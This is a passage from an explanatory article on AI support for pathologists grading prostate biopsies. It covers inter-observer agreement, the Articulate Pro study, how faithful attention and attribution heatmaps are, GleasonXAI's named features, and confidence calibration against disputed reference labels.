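# Explanations and Confidence Cues in AI Assistance for Pathologists

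## How pathologists read slides and how AI assists them

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue under magnification. In cancer care, they report whether a tumour is present, what type it is and how aggressive it looks, and other doctors use the report to plan treatment. Many hospitals now scan their glass slides so that pathologists can read them on a screen, and software can analyse the same images. It marks suspicious regions, proposes a grade and sometimes displays a confidence level. In this field, an explanation is anything on the screen that shows why the software produced its output. A confidence cue is a number, colour or label that shows the software's estimate of how likely its output for a slide or region is to be correct.

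Prostate biopsies are a good place to start, because they involve both finding cancer and judging how dangerous it is.

### From biopsy to signed report

A man with a raised blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), or a suspicious MRI scan, may have a needle biopsy. The European Association of Urology's full guideline (EAU, 2026) calls for at least twelve thin cores of tissue when no scan guides the needle, and three to five for each lesion found on MRI. Laboratory staff fix the cores, cut them into very thin sections and stain them with haematoxylin and eosin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. A scanner then produces a high-resolution digital copy of the slide, called a whole-slide image. In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2020) gave participants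 scans at 0.24 micrometres per pixel, so one centimetre of tissue spans more than 40,000 pixels. AI systems usually analyse these large images in small square tiles.

Each patient has several slides. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes Articulate Pro, a study of 1,613 cases at three English hospitals. Those cases produced about 14,000 slides, or between eight and nine each. The pathologist looks over every slide at low magnification, enlarges whatever looks odd and decides whether cancer is present. When a small cluster of glands looks suspicious but isn't conclusive, the pathologist can order immunohistochemistry, an extra antibody stain. In the prostate, it typically shows whether a gland still has its outer layer of basal cells, which cancerous glands lose. Before the hospitals introduced AI, their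 pathologists ordered this stain in 26% to 40% of cases.

Pathologists can also ask a colleague for a second opinion. At one of the hospitals, 8% of cases had at least one second opinion, while another routinely gives every case a second report. The first pathologist normally points the colleague to a particular spot or asks which of two grades fits better. The signed report then goes to a meeting of surgeons, oncologists and other specialists, who decide what to offer the patient. The average time between the laboratory receiving the tissue and the pathologist signing the report ranged from 134 hours at the fastest hospital to 303 at the slowest, including any wait for extra stains and opinions.

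### Gleason patterns and grade groups

If there is cancer, the pathologist grades it. Gleason grading is based only on how the tumour's glands are built, not on how individual cells look. *Current grading of prostate cancer* (Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders, 2025) describes the patterns in current use. In pattern 3, the glands are separate and well formed. In pattern 4, they are poorly formed, fused or cribriform, meaning a sheet of cells with sieve-like holes. In pattern 5, the gland structure is mostly gone, leaving single cells, cords or solid fields. Pathologists no longer report patterns 1 and 2 on biopsies.

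The Gleason score adds the most common pattern to the second most common. On a biopsy, a third pattern that is higher than the second takes its place. Five grade groups then sort the scores by outlook:

| Grade group | Gleason score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3+3 or lower |
| 2 | 3+4 |
| 3 | 4+3 |
| 4 | 4+4, 3+5 or 5+3 |
| 5 | 9 or 10 |

A tumour that is 55% pattern 3 and 45% pattern 4 scores 3+4 and belongs in grade group 2. If a second pathologist puts pattern 4 at 55% on the same slide, the score becomes 4+3 and the tumour moves to group 3. Both scores add up to 7, but the outlook differs a good deal. A 2016 review, *Grading of prostatic adenocarcinoma*, reports on 20,845 men who had their prostates removed. Five years after surgery, 88% of those in group 2 were free of biochemical recurrence (a return of PSA in the blood), compared with 63% in group 3.

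The difference between group 2 and group 3 can also affect treatment. *EAU-EANM-ESTRO-ESUR-ISUP-SIOG Guidelines on Prostate Cancer* (Cornford, Tilki and colleagues, 2026) allows active surveillance, which means regular tests in place of immediate treatment, for selected men in group 2 and rules it out for group 3. One of the example criteria for selection is less than 10% pattern 4, so a man whose cancer is close to half pattern 4 might not qualify under either grade. But in Articulate Pro, one patient's options did change. The pathologist had assigned group 3, the AI output was group 2, and a second pathologist agreed with group 2. This made surveillance an option, although the man chose hormones and radiotherapy.

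Searching lymph nodes for metastases differs from grading because the main danger is overlooking a tumour deposit, which may be very small, among large areas of mostly normal tissue. In prostate cancer, deposits no larger than 2 millimetres have their own label. A closer look or an extra stain will usually settle what a suspicious spot is once someone has pointed it out, but that does little to resolve whether a borderline gland is pattern 3 or 4. Prostate biopsies show the same contrast between finding cancer and grading it. *Expected impact of MRI-targeted biopsy interreader variability among uropathologists* (2024) reports that six pathologists reading biopsies for a Finnish screening trial had an agreement of 0.90 on cancer versus benign tissue, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement dropped to about 0.7 when they also had to separate group 1 from the higher groups.

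### Measuring agreement, and what counts as the correct grade

Those figures are kappa values, and most studies of AI-assisted grading report a version called weighted kappa. It measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large differences in grade more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of steps between two grades, and with quadratic weights it is the square of that number.

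Suppose a reference panel has graded ten biopsies, two in each grade group. Pathologists A and B each match the panel on eight, so both have 80% raw agreement. A grades one group 2 biopsy as group 3 and one group 3 biopsy as group 2. B grades one group 1 biopsy as group 5 and one group 5 biopsy as group 1. If either pathologist's grades were paired with the panel's at random, the average squared difference would be 4. A's actual average is (1 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.2, so A's quadratically weighted kappa is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.95. B's average is (16 + 16) ÷ 10 = 3.2, so B's kappa is 0.20. With linear weights, the kappas are closer together, at 0.875 and 0.50.

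Two kappas are comparable only if they use the same weights. Bulten and colleagues calculated agreement within one international expert panel, and the same grades gave 0.819 with quadratic weights and 0.677 with linear ones. Quadratic weights also penalize one-step errors very lightly. Pathologist A scored a near-perfect 0.95 despite twice confusing 3+4 with 4+3, a mistake that can rule out surveillance.

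Experts often make these one-step changes. In *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*, Egevad, Swanberg and colleagues (2020) had 23 leading urological pathologists independently grade photographs of 87 cancerous biopsies. In 36 cases, fewer than two thirds of the experts agreed on a grade. The set deliberately included difficult tumours, so agreement should be higher in routine work, but the reasons for disagreement were ordinary. In 13 cases the experts could not agree whether some glands were poorly formed or had been sliced at an angle, and in seven they disagreed about whether pattern 3 or pattern 4 took up more of the tumour. Estimating area by eye is unreliable. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* (Grobholz, Burn and Prause, 2025) describes a study in which pathologists typically judged areas of pattern 4 to be about half their true size.

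Some disagreements arise because professional societies have different grading rules. *Intermediate risk prostate tumors contain lethal subtypes* (2025) describes a patient with a little pattern 3 cancer and extensive intraductal carcinoma, which is tumour growing inside existing ducts. The patient was in grade group 1 under one society's rules, which left out the intraductal carcinoma, but in group 5 under another's, which counted it. The two societies have since polled 32 experts to develop joint rules, and *The Genitourinary Pathology Society and International Society of Urological Pathology Joint Expert Consultation Recommendations* (2025) defined consensus as 67% agreement.

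A study that scores pathologists as right or wrong still needs an answer key, which is usually built by consensus. Bulten and colleagues had three specialists grade each biopsy separately. When the grades differed slightly, the majority grade stood. When they differed more, the specialist furthest from the other two reviewed the biopsy again, seeing the others' grades but not their names, and any remaining disagreements went to a meeting. The procedure is sensible, and the three agreed closely even in the first round (quadratic kappa 0.925), but the resulting grades still reflect the judgment of three particular people using the grading rules of the time. The recurrence figures show that the grade groups track real differences in disease across thousands of men, but they can't establish the correct grade for a single borderline biopsy.

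### What the software returns, and when

Paige Prostate, the commercial system in Articulate Pro, flags each slide as suspicious or not suspicious. On a suspicious slide, it puts a crosshair on the spot with the strongest evidence of cancer. A second module estimates the tumour's length and the percentage of each Gleason pattern, gives a Gleason score, and adds an overlay showing where the software predicts each pattern. An overlay is any colouring, outline or marker drawn on top of the image. Other kinds show which regions most influenced the software's prediction. The research system that Bulten and colleagues tested outlined malignant glands in yellow, orange or red for patterns 3, 4 and 5 respectively, and listed percentages, a score and a grade group alongside.

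None of these outputs is a confidence cue. A slide that barely crosses the software's threshold gets the same flag as one full of tumour. A confidence score could distinguish the two if it is well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the software is right.

Pathologists can see the AI output either after reaching their own diagnosis (a second read) or from the start (a concurrent read). Paige's detection module has US authorisation as a second-read device, and Articulate Pro used both arrangements in turn. For the second read, pathologists locked their report before opening the AI results, so researchers could compare each patient's report before and after AI. Of 386 reports, 21 changed. The second read added work, and one hospital abandoned this phase after 11 cases because the data entry and compulsory reviews took too long. A concurrent read fits more easily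 into a working day but leaves no record of what the pathologist would have decided alone, so researchers have to compare different patients read with and without AI.

Expecting AI help can affect a pathologist's first opinion, even when that opinion is locked before the AI's output is shown. One pathologist in the study noticed a tiny group of glands, leaned towards benign and considered ordering immunohistochemistry, but held off because they expected the software to flag the spot. It did, and after the stain the final report was grade group 1 cancer. The case looks like a cancer that the pathologist missed and the AI caught, but the pathologist said they would have ordered the stain if there had been no AI.

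### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Reported trust is how much pathologists say they trust a system, reliance is how far their decisions follow its advice, and accuracy is how often the final diagnosis matches the reference standard. These measures can diverge, as they did in Articulate Pro. All eight pathologists who answered the final survey felt confident that, in most cases, tissue the software had not flagged would turn out benign. In the second-read phase, 43 of the 54 unflagged cases were benign, and nine of the other eleven had the inconclusive diagnosis that sits between benign and cancer. In the concurrent phase, 114 of 120 unflagged cases were benign. These counts probably make the software look somewhat better than it was, because the reference standard was the final report, which pathologists signed with the AI output available to them.

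The survey was also a poor guide to the pathologists' own behaviour. Only one of the eight thought AI might reduce requests for immunohistochemistry. Yet between the phase without AI and the concurrent phase, the share of cases with a request fell from 39% to 24% at one hospital, from 26% to 14% at the second and from 40% to 21% at the third. A before-and-after comparison can't show that the software caused all of the drop.

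Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong:

| | Pathologist follows the advice | Pathologist overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: good advice goes to waste |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance; automation bias in the strict sense if the pathologist's first judgement was correct | Appropriate reliance |

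Real cases don't always fit the four cells. In Articulate Pro, one patient's diagnosis changed from group 2 to group 3 after the AI had output group 4. Both the first opinion and the AI's advice were wrong by the final standard, but their disagreement led to a second look.

The table also shows why a rise in accuracy is hard to interpret. If software grades 90 of 100 biopsies correctly and a pathologist working alone would grade 80 correctly, the pathologist can reach 90 by accepting every suggestion without judging any of them. A pathologist who instead follows 88 of the 90 correct suggestions and replaces six of the ten wrong ones with the right grade reaches 94, while relying on the software less. An explanation or confidence cue that only made the software more persuasive would push the pathologist towards the first result, and it would look like a success in a study that compared only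 aided with unaided reading. An explanation or cue is worth showing only if it helps pathologists tell right advice from wrong advice.

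## What attention maps and tissue overlays show

A pathologist who opens a case with AI output might see outlines around some glands, red and blue shading over the whole slide, or a phrase such as "cribriform glands". These displays come from different calculations, and some are much easier to check against the tissue than others.

### Four kinds of display

A segmentation overlay shows the prediction itself. The system that Bulten and colleagues tested uses red outlines for glands it labels pattern 5, so a pathologist can look at the same glands and agree or disagree. The overlay can also partly explain the overall grade. If the software adds up the outlined areas to reach its Gleason score, a pathologist who thinks one large "pattern 4" area is really pattern 3 can see roughly how the score would change. But the overlay doesn't explain why the system gave a particular gland its label.

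Other software predicts a single label for the whole slide, such as "metastasis present". It has no outlines to display, so developers often add a heatmap, which colours the tissue on a scale from cold to warm. Some heatmaps are attention maps, which show the weight the model gave each tile when combining the tiles. Others are attribution maps, which are calculated separately after the prediction and estimate how much each region contributed to it. Some newer systems also name the features behind the output, in single terms or full sentences.

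| Display | What a strong colour or high number means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation overlay | The software assigned this label to this spot | Why it assigned that label |
| Attention map | This tile had a large weight in the slide-level prediction | Whether the tile counted for or against the prediction |
| Attribution map | One method estimates that this region moved the prediction | Which feature in the region did so, and whether the estimate is right |
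| Named features or text | The software detected this feature | Whether the name fits the tissue, and whether the feature affected the prediction |

### How attention maps work

Many slide-level systems use multiple instance learning, a way of training a model when only a whole group of items has a label. Here the group is a slide and the items are its tiles. Developers need a diagnosis for each slide, but nobody has to outline the tumour. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, introduced a version that many pathology models still use:

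1. The software cuts the slide into tiles, often thousands of them.
2. An image network turns each tile k into a list of numbers, h_k, that summarises its appearance.
3. A small network gives each tile a score, s_k = wᵀ tanh(V h_k), where w and V hold values learned in training.
4. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, a_k = exp(s_k) ÷ Σ_j exp(s_j). The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
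5. The model combines the tiles into one slide vector, z = Σ_k a_k h_k.
6. A classifier turns z into a prediction for the slide.

The attention map colours each tile according to a_k.

Suppose a slide has three tiles with scores of 2, 0 and 0. Their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Scores of −3, −5 and −5 on another slide give the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A display that colors the highest-weighted tile red will show a red tile on both slides. The map ranks tiles within a slide and doesn't measure how suspicious any of them is, so a benign slide can have a bright red spot.

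A tile's weight also depends on the rest of the slide. On a slide of 10,000 tiles, a tile that scores 10 gets a weight of 0.69 if all the others score 0, but 0.0001 if they all score 10 too. A tiny tumour deposit could therefore stand out far more than the same tissue would on a slide full of tumour.

The weights also don't show whether a tile counted for or against cancer. Suppose the final classifier is a weighted sum in which a positive total means cancer. Each tile then contributes its attention weight multiplied by a value that the classifier assigns to its features. If the three tiles in the first example have values of −1, 10 and 0, they contribute about −0.8, +1.1 and 0, so the slide is classified as cancer. The first tile is the reddest on the map even though it counted against cancer, and the second tile, which produced the result, is barely coloured.

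Real models often have further non-linear layers, which weaken the link between weight and prediction even more. Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, point out that tiles with low attention can still contribute substantially. From the start, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling described the weights only as a proxy for tile-level scores, though they hoped that high weights would fall on the tiles responsible for a positive label.

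### Attribution maps

Attribution methods start with the prediction and estimate what produced it. Several use gradients, which measure how much the model's output would change if one number in the model or its input rose slightly.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a common choice for convolutional networks, which pass small pattern detectors across an image. A late layer of such a network holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid, A_m, records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM first works out how much each pattern matters to the score y for a class such as "tumour", and then adds the grids together:

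α_m = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂y/∂A_m(i, j)

Grad-CAM(i, j) = max(0, Σ_m α_m A_m(i, j))

Suppose a gland has a value of 4 for a pattern whose α is 0.5, and a value of 3 for a pattern whose α is −1. The total is 2 − 3 = −1, which Grad-CAM replaces with zero. The gland contains evidence against the class, but on the map it looks the same as irrelevant tissue.

The map is also coarse. ResNet-50, a widely used network, reduces a 224-by-224-pixel image to a 7-by-7 grid, so each square covers 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth blobs on a Grad-CAM display come from enlarging that grid, so their edges shouldn't be read as the edges of a gland.

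Integrated gradients can give each pixel its own value. The method starts from a baseline image b, often plain black, and changes it gradually into the real image x. Along the way, it adds up the gradients of the output F for each pixel i:

attribution_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (b + t(x − b)) dt

In integrated gradients, the pixel attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the real image and its output for a baseline image. Grad-CAM does not guarantee this. Integrated gradients also keeps negative values, so a display can separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

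A white baseline gives white pixels almost no attribution, because the formula multiplies by x_i − b_i, which is close to zero for them. White seems a natural baseline for a stained slide because the slide's empty space is white. But that empty space includes the open middle of a gland, which pathologists use to tell a well-formed gland from a poorly formed one.

Another option is to attribute the prediction to structures that pathologists recognise. In *Explain Any Pathological Concept*, Xu, Hou and Chen calculated Shapley values for the cells, glands and tissue regions in images from colonoscopy. A Shapley value is the average change in a prediction from adding one piece of the image to different combinations of the others. The full calculation would take too long for a typical image, which has 286 cells, so they trained a small network to imitate each large model and calculated the values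 on the small network. The values apply to the large model only to the extent that the two behave alike.

One result from Xu and colleagues also suggests that it is hard to test a model on parts of an image. Given segmented cells, the three models classified only 2% to 8% of adenomas (benign growths) correctly, compared with 94% to 99% when given whole tissue regions. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to missing context. They may be right, but an image with most of its content hidden is also very different from the training images, and this difference alone could push the predictions towards "normal".

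Researchers usually trace a slide-level model's prediction back to tiles, not to individual pixels. A common tile is 256 pixels wide at 0.5 micrometres per pixel, so each coloured square on the map is 128 micrometres wide and can contain many cells. Even a perfect tile-level map wouldn't identify which of those cells influenced the prediction.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's prediction, and plausible if it looks right to an expert. A map can be one without the other. Suppose a model has learned to detect cancer from a slight difference in staining at the hospital that supplied most of the cancer slides. A faithful map might colour large areas of ordinary tissue, which would look wrong to a pathologist and expose the problem. A map that neatly coloured the tumour would look convincing and hide it. Pathologists who rate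 attribution maps are judging plausibility, because they can't see the model's calculation.

In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness by removing tiles. They ranked a slide's tiles by heatmap value and divided them into 100 groups. They removed one group at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and reran the model after each removal until no tiles were left. Then they repeated the process starting with the lowest-ranked group.

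If the map is faithful, the prediction should fall quickly when the top-ranked tiles are removed first and hold steady when the bottom-ranked tiles are removed first. The test score is the model's average output in the bottom-first run minus its average output in the top-first run. For example, if the tumour score averages 0.85 in the bottom-first run and 0.15 in the top-first run, the map scores 0.70. A random ranking should score close to zero because neither order should lower the output faster than the other.

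The test needs no expert labels, and it avoids the problem of blacked-out pixels because these models accept any number of tiles. But a slide reduced to its last few tiles isn't much like a normal slide either, so the final steps of each run are probably less informative than the early ones.

### Which heatmaps were faithful

Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues used ten datasets: four for classification, two for predicting a continuous measurement and four for predicting survival. They tested each dataset with every pairing of two image networks and three designs for combining tiles, which made 60 settings. In each setting they compared six heatmap methods and a random ranking, with ranks from 1 (most faithful) to 7.

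| Method | How it scores a tile | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Runs the model on that tile alone | 1.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Passes the output back through the model layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a baseline and the real tile features | 2.8 |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the tile's features by their gradients | Between 4.4 and 5.9 |
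| Attention | Uses the model's attention weights | Between 4.4 and 5.9 |
| Squared gradients | Squares the gradients, which removes their sign | Between 4.4 and 5.9 |

The top three methods far outperformed the rest across almost all tasks and designs. Attention maps, the most common method, fell into the same group as the random ranking. They were more competitive in classification, the type of task most like finding a tumour, than in predicting survival or continuous measurements.

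The best method depended mainly on the model's design. Single did best with ordinary attention models, while layer-wise relevance propagation did best with transformers, which let tiles influence each other before the model combines them. That makes sense, because Single runs each tile alone and so misses anything the tile might contribute through its neighbours. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues recommend testing several methods on each new model.

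None of the ten tasks involved Gleason grading. The task closest to routine diagnosis was finding breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes, where the models were almost perfect. Some models that predicted a gene mutation in lung cancer did only modestly better than chance. A faithful map of a weak model shows where its predictions come from, which is useful to developers but gives a pathologist little reason to follow the model's advice.

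The researchers also trained a model on the total activity of a gene in small areas of breast cancer tissue, then compared its heatmaps with measurements of the gene's activity at individual spots. For one gene, FASN, the three best methods had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measurements on three of four slides. Attention maps had lower correlations for both genes tested. Four slides is a small sample, but comparing heatmaps with measurements is a stronger check than judging whether the colours look sensible.

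Another experiment suggests that a faithful map can reveal possible shortcuts. A model predicted whether head and neck tumours contained human papillomavirus (HPV), and the researchers looked at the 10% of tiles with the highest attribution. In one group of HPV-positive slides, these tiles had a high share of inflammatory cells outside the tumour. Every slide in that group came from the tonsil, where HPV-related cancers often grow, so the model may have learned to recognise tonsil tissue instead of infected tumour. A pathologist examined five HPV-positive slides from a different group and found none of the typical signs of the virus. The model may have found a pattern that pathologists don't know, or it may have used another shortcut, and the map alone can't show which.

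Even a faithful map can leave out tissue that would have supported the same prediction. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, searched breast biopsy slides for small sets of tiles that preserved the model's answer and kept its probability within 0.05 of the original. In 73% of the slides, they found at least two separate sets of eight tiles that met both conditions. A single heatmap merges these sets into one ranking, so a pathologist might wrongly assume the paler areas are unimportant.

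Li and Su also ran two tests on attention maps across nine datasets and nine model designs. When they kept only the top-ranked tiles, macro-F1 (a 0-to-1 performance measure that averages accuracy-like scores over the classes) fell by 0.078. When they removed only those tiles, it changed by just 0.033. So the top tiles were neither enough to reproduce the model's performance nor essential to it. Li and Su were promoting a competing method for choosing tiles, but their results fit the larger comparison. Removing the top tiles had a small effect partly because the tissue contains duplicate evidence, which can make even a good map look less faithful in a removal test.

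### GleasonXAI and named features

Even when a heatmap highlights the right gland, the pathologist still has to guess what the software detected there. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and Mehrtens (2025) tried to remove that guesswork with GleasonXAI, which predicts named features such as "cribriform glands" or "single cells" and derives the Gleason pattern from them.

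The data came from 1,015 tissue microarray cores, which are small discs of tissue arranged in rows on a slide. Fifty-four pathologists from ten countries took part, with a median of 15 years' experience. Most of them outlined features within areas already labeled with a Gleason pattern and chose a description for each outline. They could disagree with the pattern, although seeing it first probably increased their agreement. Each core in the final set had descriptions from three pathologists.

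The system uses nine features: two for pattern 3, three for pattern 4 and four for pattern 5. It assigns a probability to each feature at every pixel, then adds up the probabilities within each pattern. Suppose it gives 0.35 to poorly formed glands, 0.25 to cribriform glands and 0.40 to solid groups of tumour cells. The first two features belong to pattern 4, so pattern 4 has the highest total, at 0.60. But the most likely single feature is solid groups, which belongs to pattern 5. An overlay of features could therefore indicate a different pattern from an overlay of patterns at the same spot, and a pathologist would need to know which one determined the grade.

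All three pathologists chose the same Gleason pattern for 61% of the tissue pixels but the same feature for only 45%. About 14% of the pixels had no majority feature. GleasonXAI was trained on soft labels instead of the usual majority vote, which discards pixels without a majority. If two pathologists chose "poorly formed glands" and one chose "cribriform glands", the training target was two thirds for the first and one third for the second.

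The main result was a Dice score of 0.713 for Gleason patterns, compared with 0.691 for conventional models that learned the patterns directly. The Dice score measures how well two areas overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared area ÷ (first area + second area)

Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 71 pixels have a Dice score of 0.71. The improvement of 0.022 is small, the test set was 15% of the cores, and the Dice calculation left out pixels where the three pathologists had no majority. So I would be cautious about calling GleasonXAI better at finding patterns, but naming the features didn't seem to make it worse.

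The system's explanations were weakest for some of the features where pathologists most need help. Among the features it predicted, accuracy was lowest for poorly formed glands (44%) and highest for individual well-formed glands (74%). Poorly formed glands were also a common source of disagreement among the experts that Egevad and colleagues studied. The system gave some probability to comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside tumour glands) but never ranked it as the most likely feature. It usually confused rare features with others from the same pattern, so the grade could be right even when the stated reason was wrong. In an early trial on whole slides, its precision for pattern 5 also needed improvement.

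This design lets a pathologist check a specific claim. If the software labels a gland "cribriform", the pathologist can look for the sieve-like holes, and if they aren't there, the support for pattern 4 is weaker. The features are also what the software actually uses to calculate the pattern, because it adds their probabilities. But an ordinary neural network still identifies the features from the pixels, and the label "cribriform" doesn't show what in the image triggered it.

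Mittmann and colleagues measured how well GleasonXAI matched annotations, not how pathologists used its output, so these results don't show that pathologists grade better with it. They cite a study of melanoma diagnosis and another of prostate MRI for the claim that this kind of explanation raises trust and shortens reading time. Researchers could test GleasonXAI itself by giving pathologists the same predictions with and without the feature names and comparing how often they accept incorrect predictions.

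### Concepts and written explanations

GleasonXAI depended on a large team of annotators. Other developers avoid that annotation work by using vision-language models, which learn from pairs of images and captions and can score how well a tile matches a phrase. Sun, Tessier and colleagues used one such model, CONCH, to build Concept MIL. They asked GPT-4o for features that identify a tumour and had a pathologist refine the list. They then trained a model to predict the slide's label from a weighted sum of the feature scores on selected tiles, so anyone can trace how much each feature added to the result.

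That arithmetic is faithful, but the feature names can still be wrong. In an early experiment, CONCH gave tiles of fat cells high scores for "fibrous tissue". A display would have correctly shown that the "fibrous tissue" score affected the prediction, even though the tissue was fat. The researchers then had a pathologist inspect five high-scoring tiles for each feature and removed the features whose names didn't match the tiles.

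The finished model had accuracy above 0.9 on both lymph node metastases and prostate biopsies, and about 85% to 87% of its top 20 tiles lay within tumour. In a user study, its features matched the ones pathologists use. These results are good evidence that the explanations are plausible, but they don't show whether the explanations help anyone reach a better diagnosis.

*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOPE, a system that explains what distinguishes a whole class of slides, such as one type of kidney cancer. SCOPE uses 989 terms, too many to check easily by hand, and a language model turns the leading ones into a short description. The researchers compared the descriptions with known features of 11 classes, using a score that falls when a description includes wrong features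 or misses expected ones. A language model did the scoring, and its scores correlated at 0.87 with a pathologist's on 47 explanations.

Scoring every term by its similarity to the image, a common approach, reached 0.11 out of 1, about the same as the 0.09 for randomly chosen terms. SCOPE, which makes the terms compete so that only about 25 describe each slide, reached 0.50. Concept MIL also relies on similarity scores, but it uses a short, hand-checked list of terms, so the 0.11 result does not necessarily apply to it.

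An accurate classifier didn't guarantee an accurate description. SCOPE's classifiers performed well with all three vision-language models, but the explanation scores were 0.50, 0.27 and 0.22. The most common error was naming a feature that doesn't belong in the organ. For HPV-positive head and neck cancer, the text included some features that other studies support, but also a comparison to basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. A reader without specialist knowledge could easily fail to tell the sound part from the doubtful part.

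These scores measure agreement with textbook descriptions, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If a classifier used an unusual feature, an accurate description of it would score lower. Other evidence suggests that the terms capture much of what the classifier uses. When Lazard and colleagues made predictions from the terms alone, the average area under the ROC curve (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell by only 0.02. This result supports the terms as a set but does not show that any one term is faithful. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) describes a general way to test individual concepts by hiding the relevant part of an image and measuring the response. Faithfulness varied between concepts, so an average score for a system could hide some unreliable explanations.

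Written reasoning is even harder to check, because a model can write a fluent argument for an answer it reached some other way. In *TeamPath*, Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested a system that answers questions about pathology images and writes out its reasoning. They collected pathologists' answers and reasoning on ten questions from each of five categories, then had AI models check and correct them. Accuracy rose significantly across the categories. But the models made their corrections after the pathologists had finished, so the pathologists could not accept good corrections or reject bad ones. The gain came from the software's edits, and the experiment did not test whether reading its reasoning would have improved the pathologists' own decisions.

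## What a confidence score means for a slide or a region

When a screen shows "grade group 2, 90%", the 90% could be any of four quantities that are often called confidence. Developers calculate each one differently, and each supports a different conclusion.

| What the software displays | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | The model's last layer gave this label a value of 0.90 | How often the model is right when it gives that value |
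| Calibrated probability | On comparable past slides, about 90% of such predictions were right | Whether this slide is comparable |
| Agreement between repeated runs or several models | The runs or models gave similar answers | Whether they all made the same mistake |
| Conformal prediction set, such as "group 2 or 3" | At least 90% of sets made this way contain the correct label | Which label in the set is correct |

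Some scores fit none of these rows. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) defines confidence for software that grades larynx biopsies as the gap between the scores of the two most likely labels. If the model gives 0.60 to carcinoma and 0.35 to high-grade dysplasia (severely abnormal tissue that has not become invasive), the screen shows 25%. A pathologist could easily mistake that for a 25% chance that the answer is right.

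### Calibration

A classifier's last layer usually applies softmax, so its outputs look like probabilities, but a network can fit its training slides so closely that it gives values near 1 even to new slides it gets wrong. In a calibrated model, by contrast:

P(prediction is right | stated probability = p) = p, for every p

Researchers usually summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins by stated probability, compare each bin's average with how often the model was right, and weight the gaps by the number of predictions in each bin:

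ECE = Σ_b (n_b ÷ N) × |observed frequency in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

Suppose software makes 60 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 54 (90%) right. It makes another 40 at 70% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the scores going into softmax by a number T chosen on held-out images. If two labels score 4 and 0, softmax gives the leading label a probability of 0.98. Setting T to 2 lowers that to 0.88 without changing which label leads. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) used this method on images of single blood cells and cut the ECE from 2.3% to 0.8%.

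A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. If 40% of a laboratory's biopsies contain cancer, software that displays "40% chance of cancer" on every slide has an ECE of about zero but doesn't help the pathologist tell which slides contain cancer. A useful score must also be higher when the software is right than when it is wrong.

The average can also hide a group of slides on which the score is badly off. Suppose software displays 90% confidence on 100 slides and is right on 79 of the 80 easy ones but only 11 of the 20 hard ones. Its calibration looks perfect because it is right on 90 of the 100 slides, but it is right on only 55% of the hard ones.

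Liu and Hassanpour (2026), in *SCALE*, found this pattern in images of bowel polyps that seven pathologists had each classified as one of two types. They tested eight models, most of them pathology foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on many tissue images and reuse for different tasks. Overall, the ECE ranged from 0.022 to 0.045. It was no higher than 0.035 on images where at least six pathologists agreed, but ranged from 0.111 to 0.310 on those where they split four to three.

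Some of that gap is probably noise. The disputed group had only 164 images, or about 11 for each of the 15 bins, so even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE near 0.1. Chance could explain much of the lowest figure, but not the highest. Temperature scaling only reduced the average ECE on the disputed images from 0.191 to 0.175. Training on labels that reflected the pathologists' actual votes reduced it to 0.123.

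### Certainty about cases that experts dispute

When the answer key is a majority vote, even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can fail to show that pathologists disagreed. Suppose four of seven pathologists call a biopsy grade group 3 and the other three call it group 2, so the answer key records group 3. Software that displays "group 3, 99%" is counted as right, and its 99% is well calibrated if it matches the panel's majority on 99% of the slides where it displays that score.

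But that 99% is the chance of matching one panel. If four sevenths of all qualified pathologists would choose group 3, the next pathologist to look at the slide has a 57% chance of choosing it, and a new panel of seven has only about a 65% chance of reaching a majority for it. A score can therefore pass the usual test and still mislead a pathologist who reads "99%" as near-certainty about the disease or about what a colleague would say.

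More data from the same panel wouldn't fix this. The developers would need several separate opinions on each slide, and would have to train and test the software against the spread of those opinions. GleasonXAI does this for training, using soft labels. A display could then show that about four in seven experts would choose group 3, which is more useful when the choice affects whether surveillance is an option.

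### Agreement between repeated runs or models

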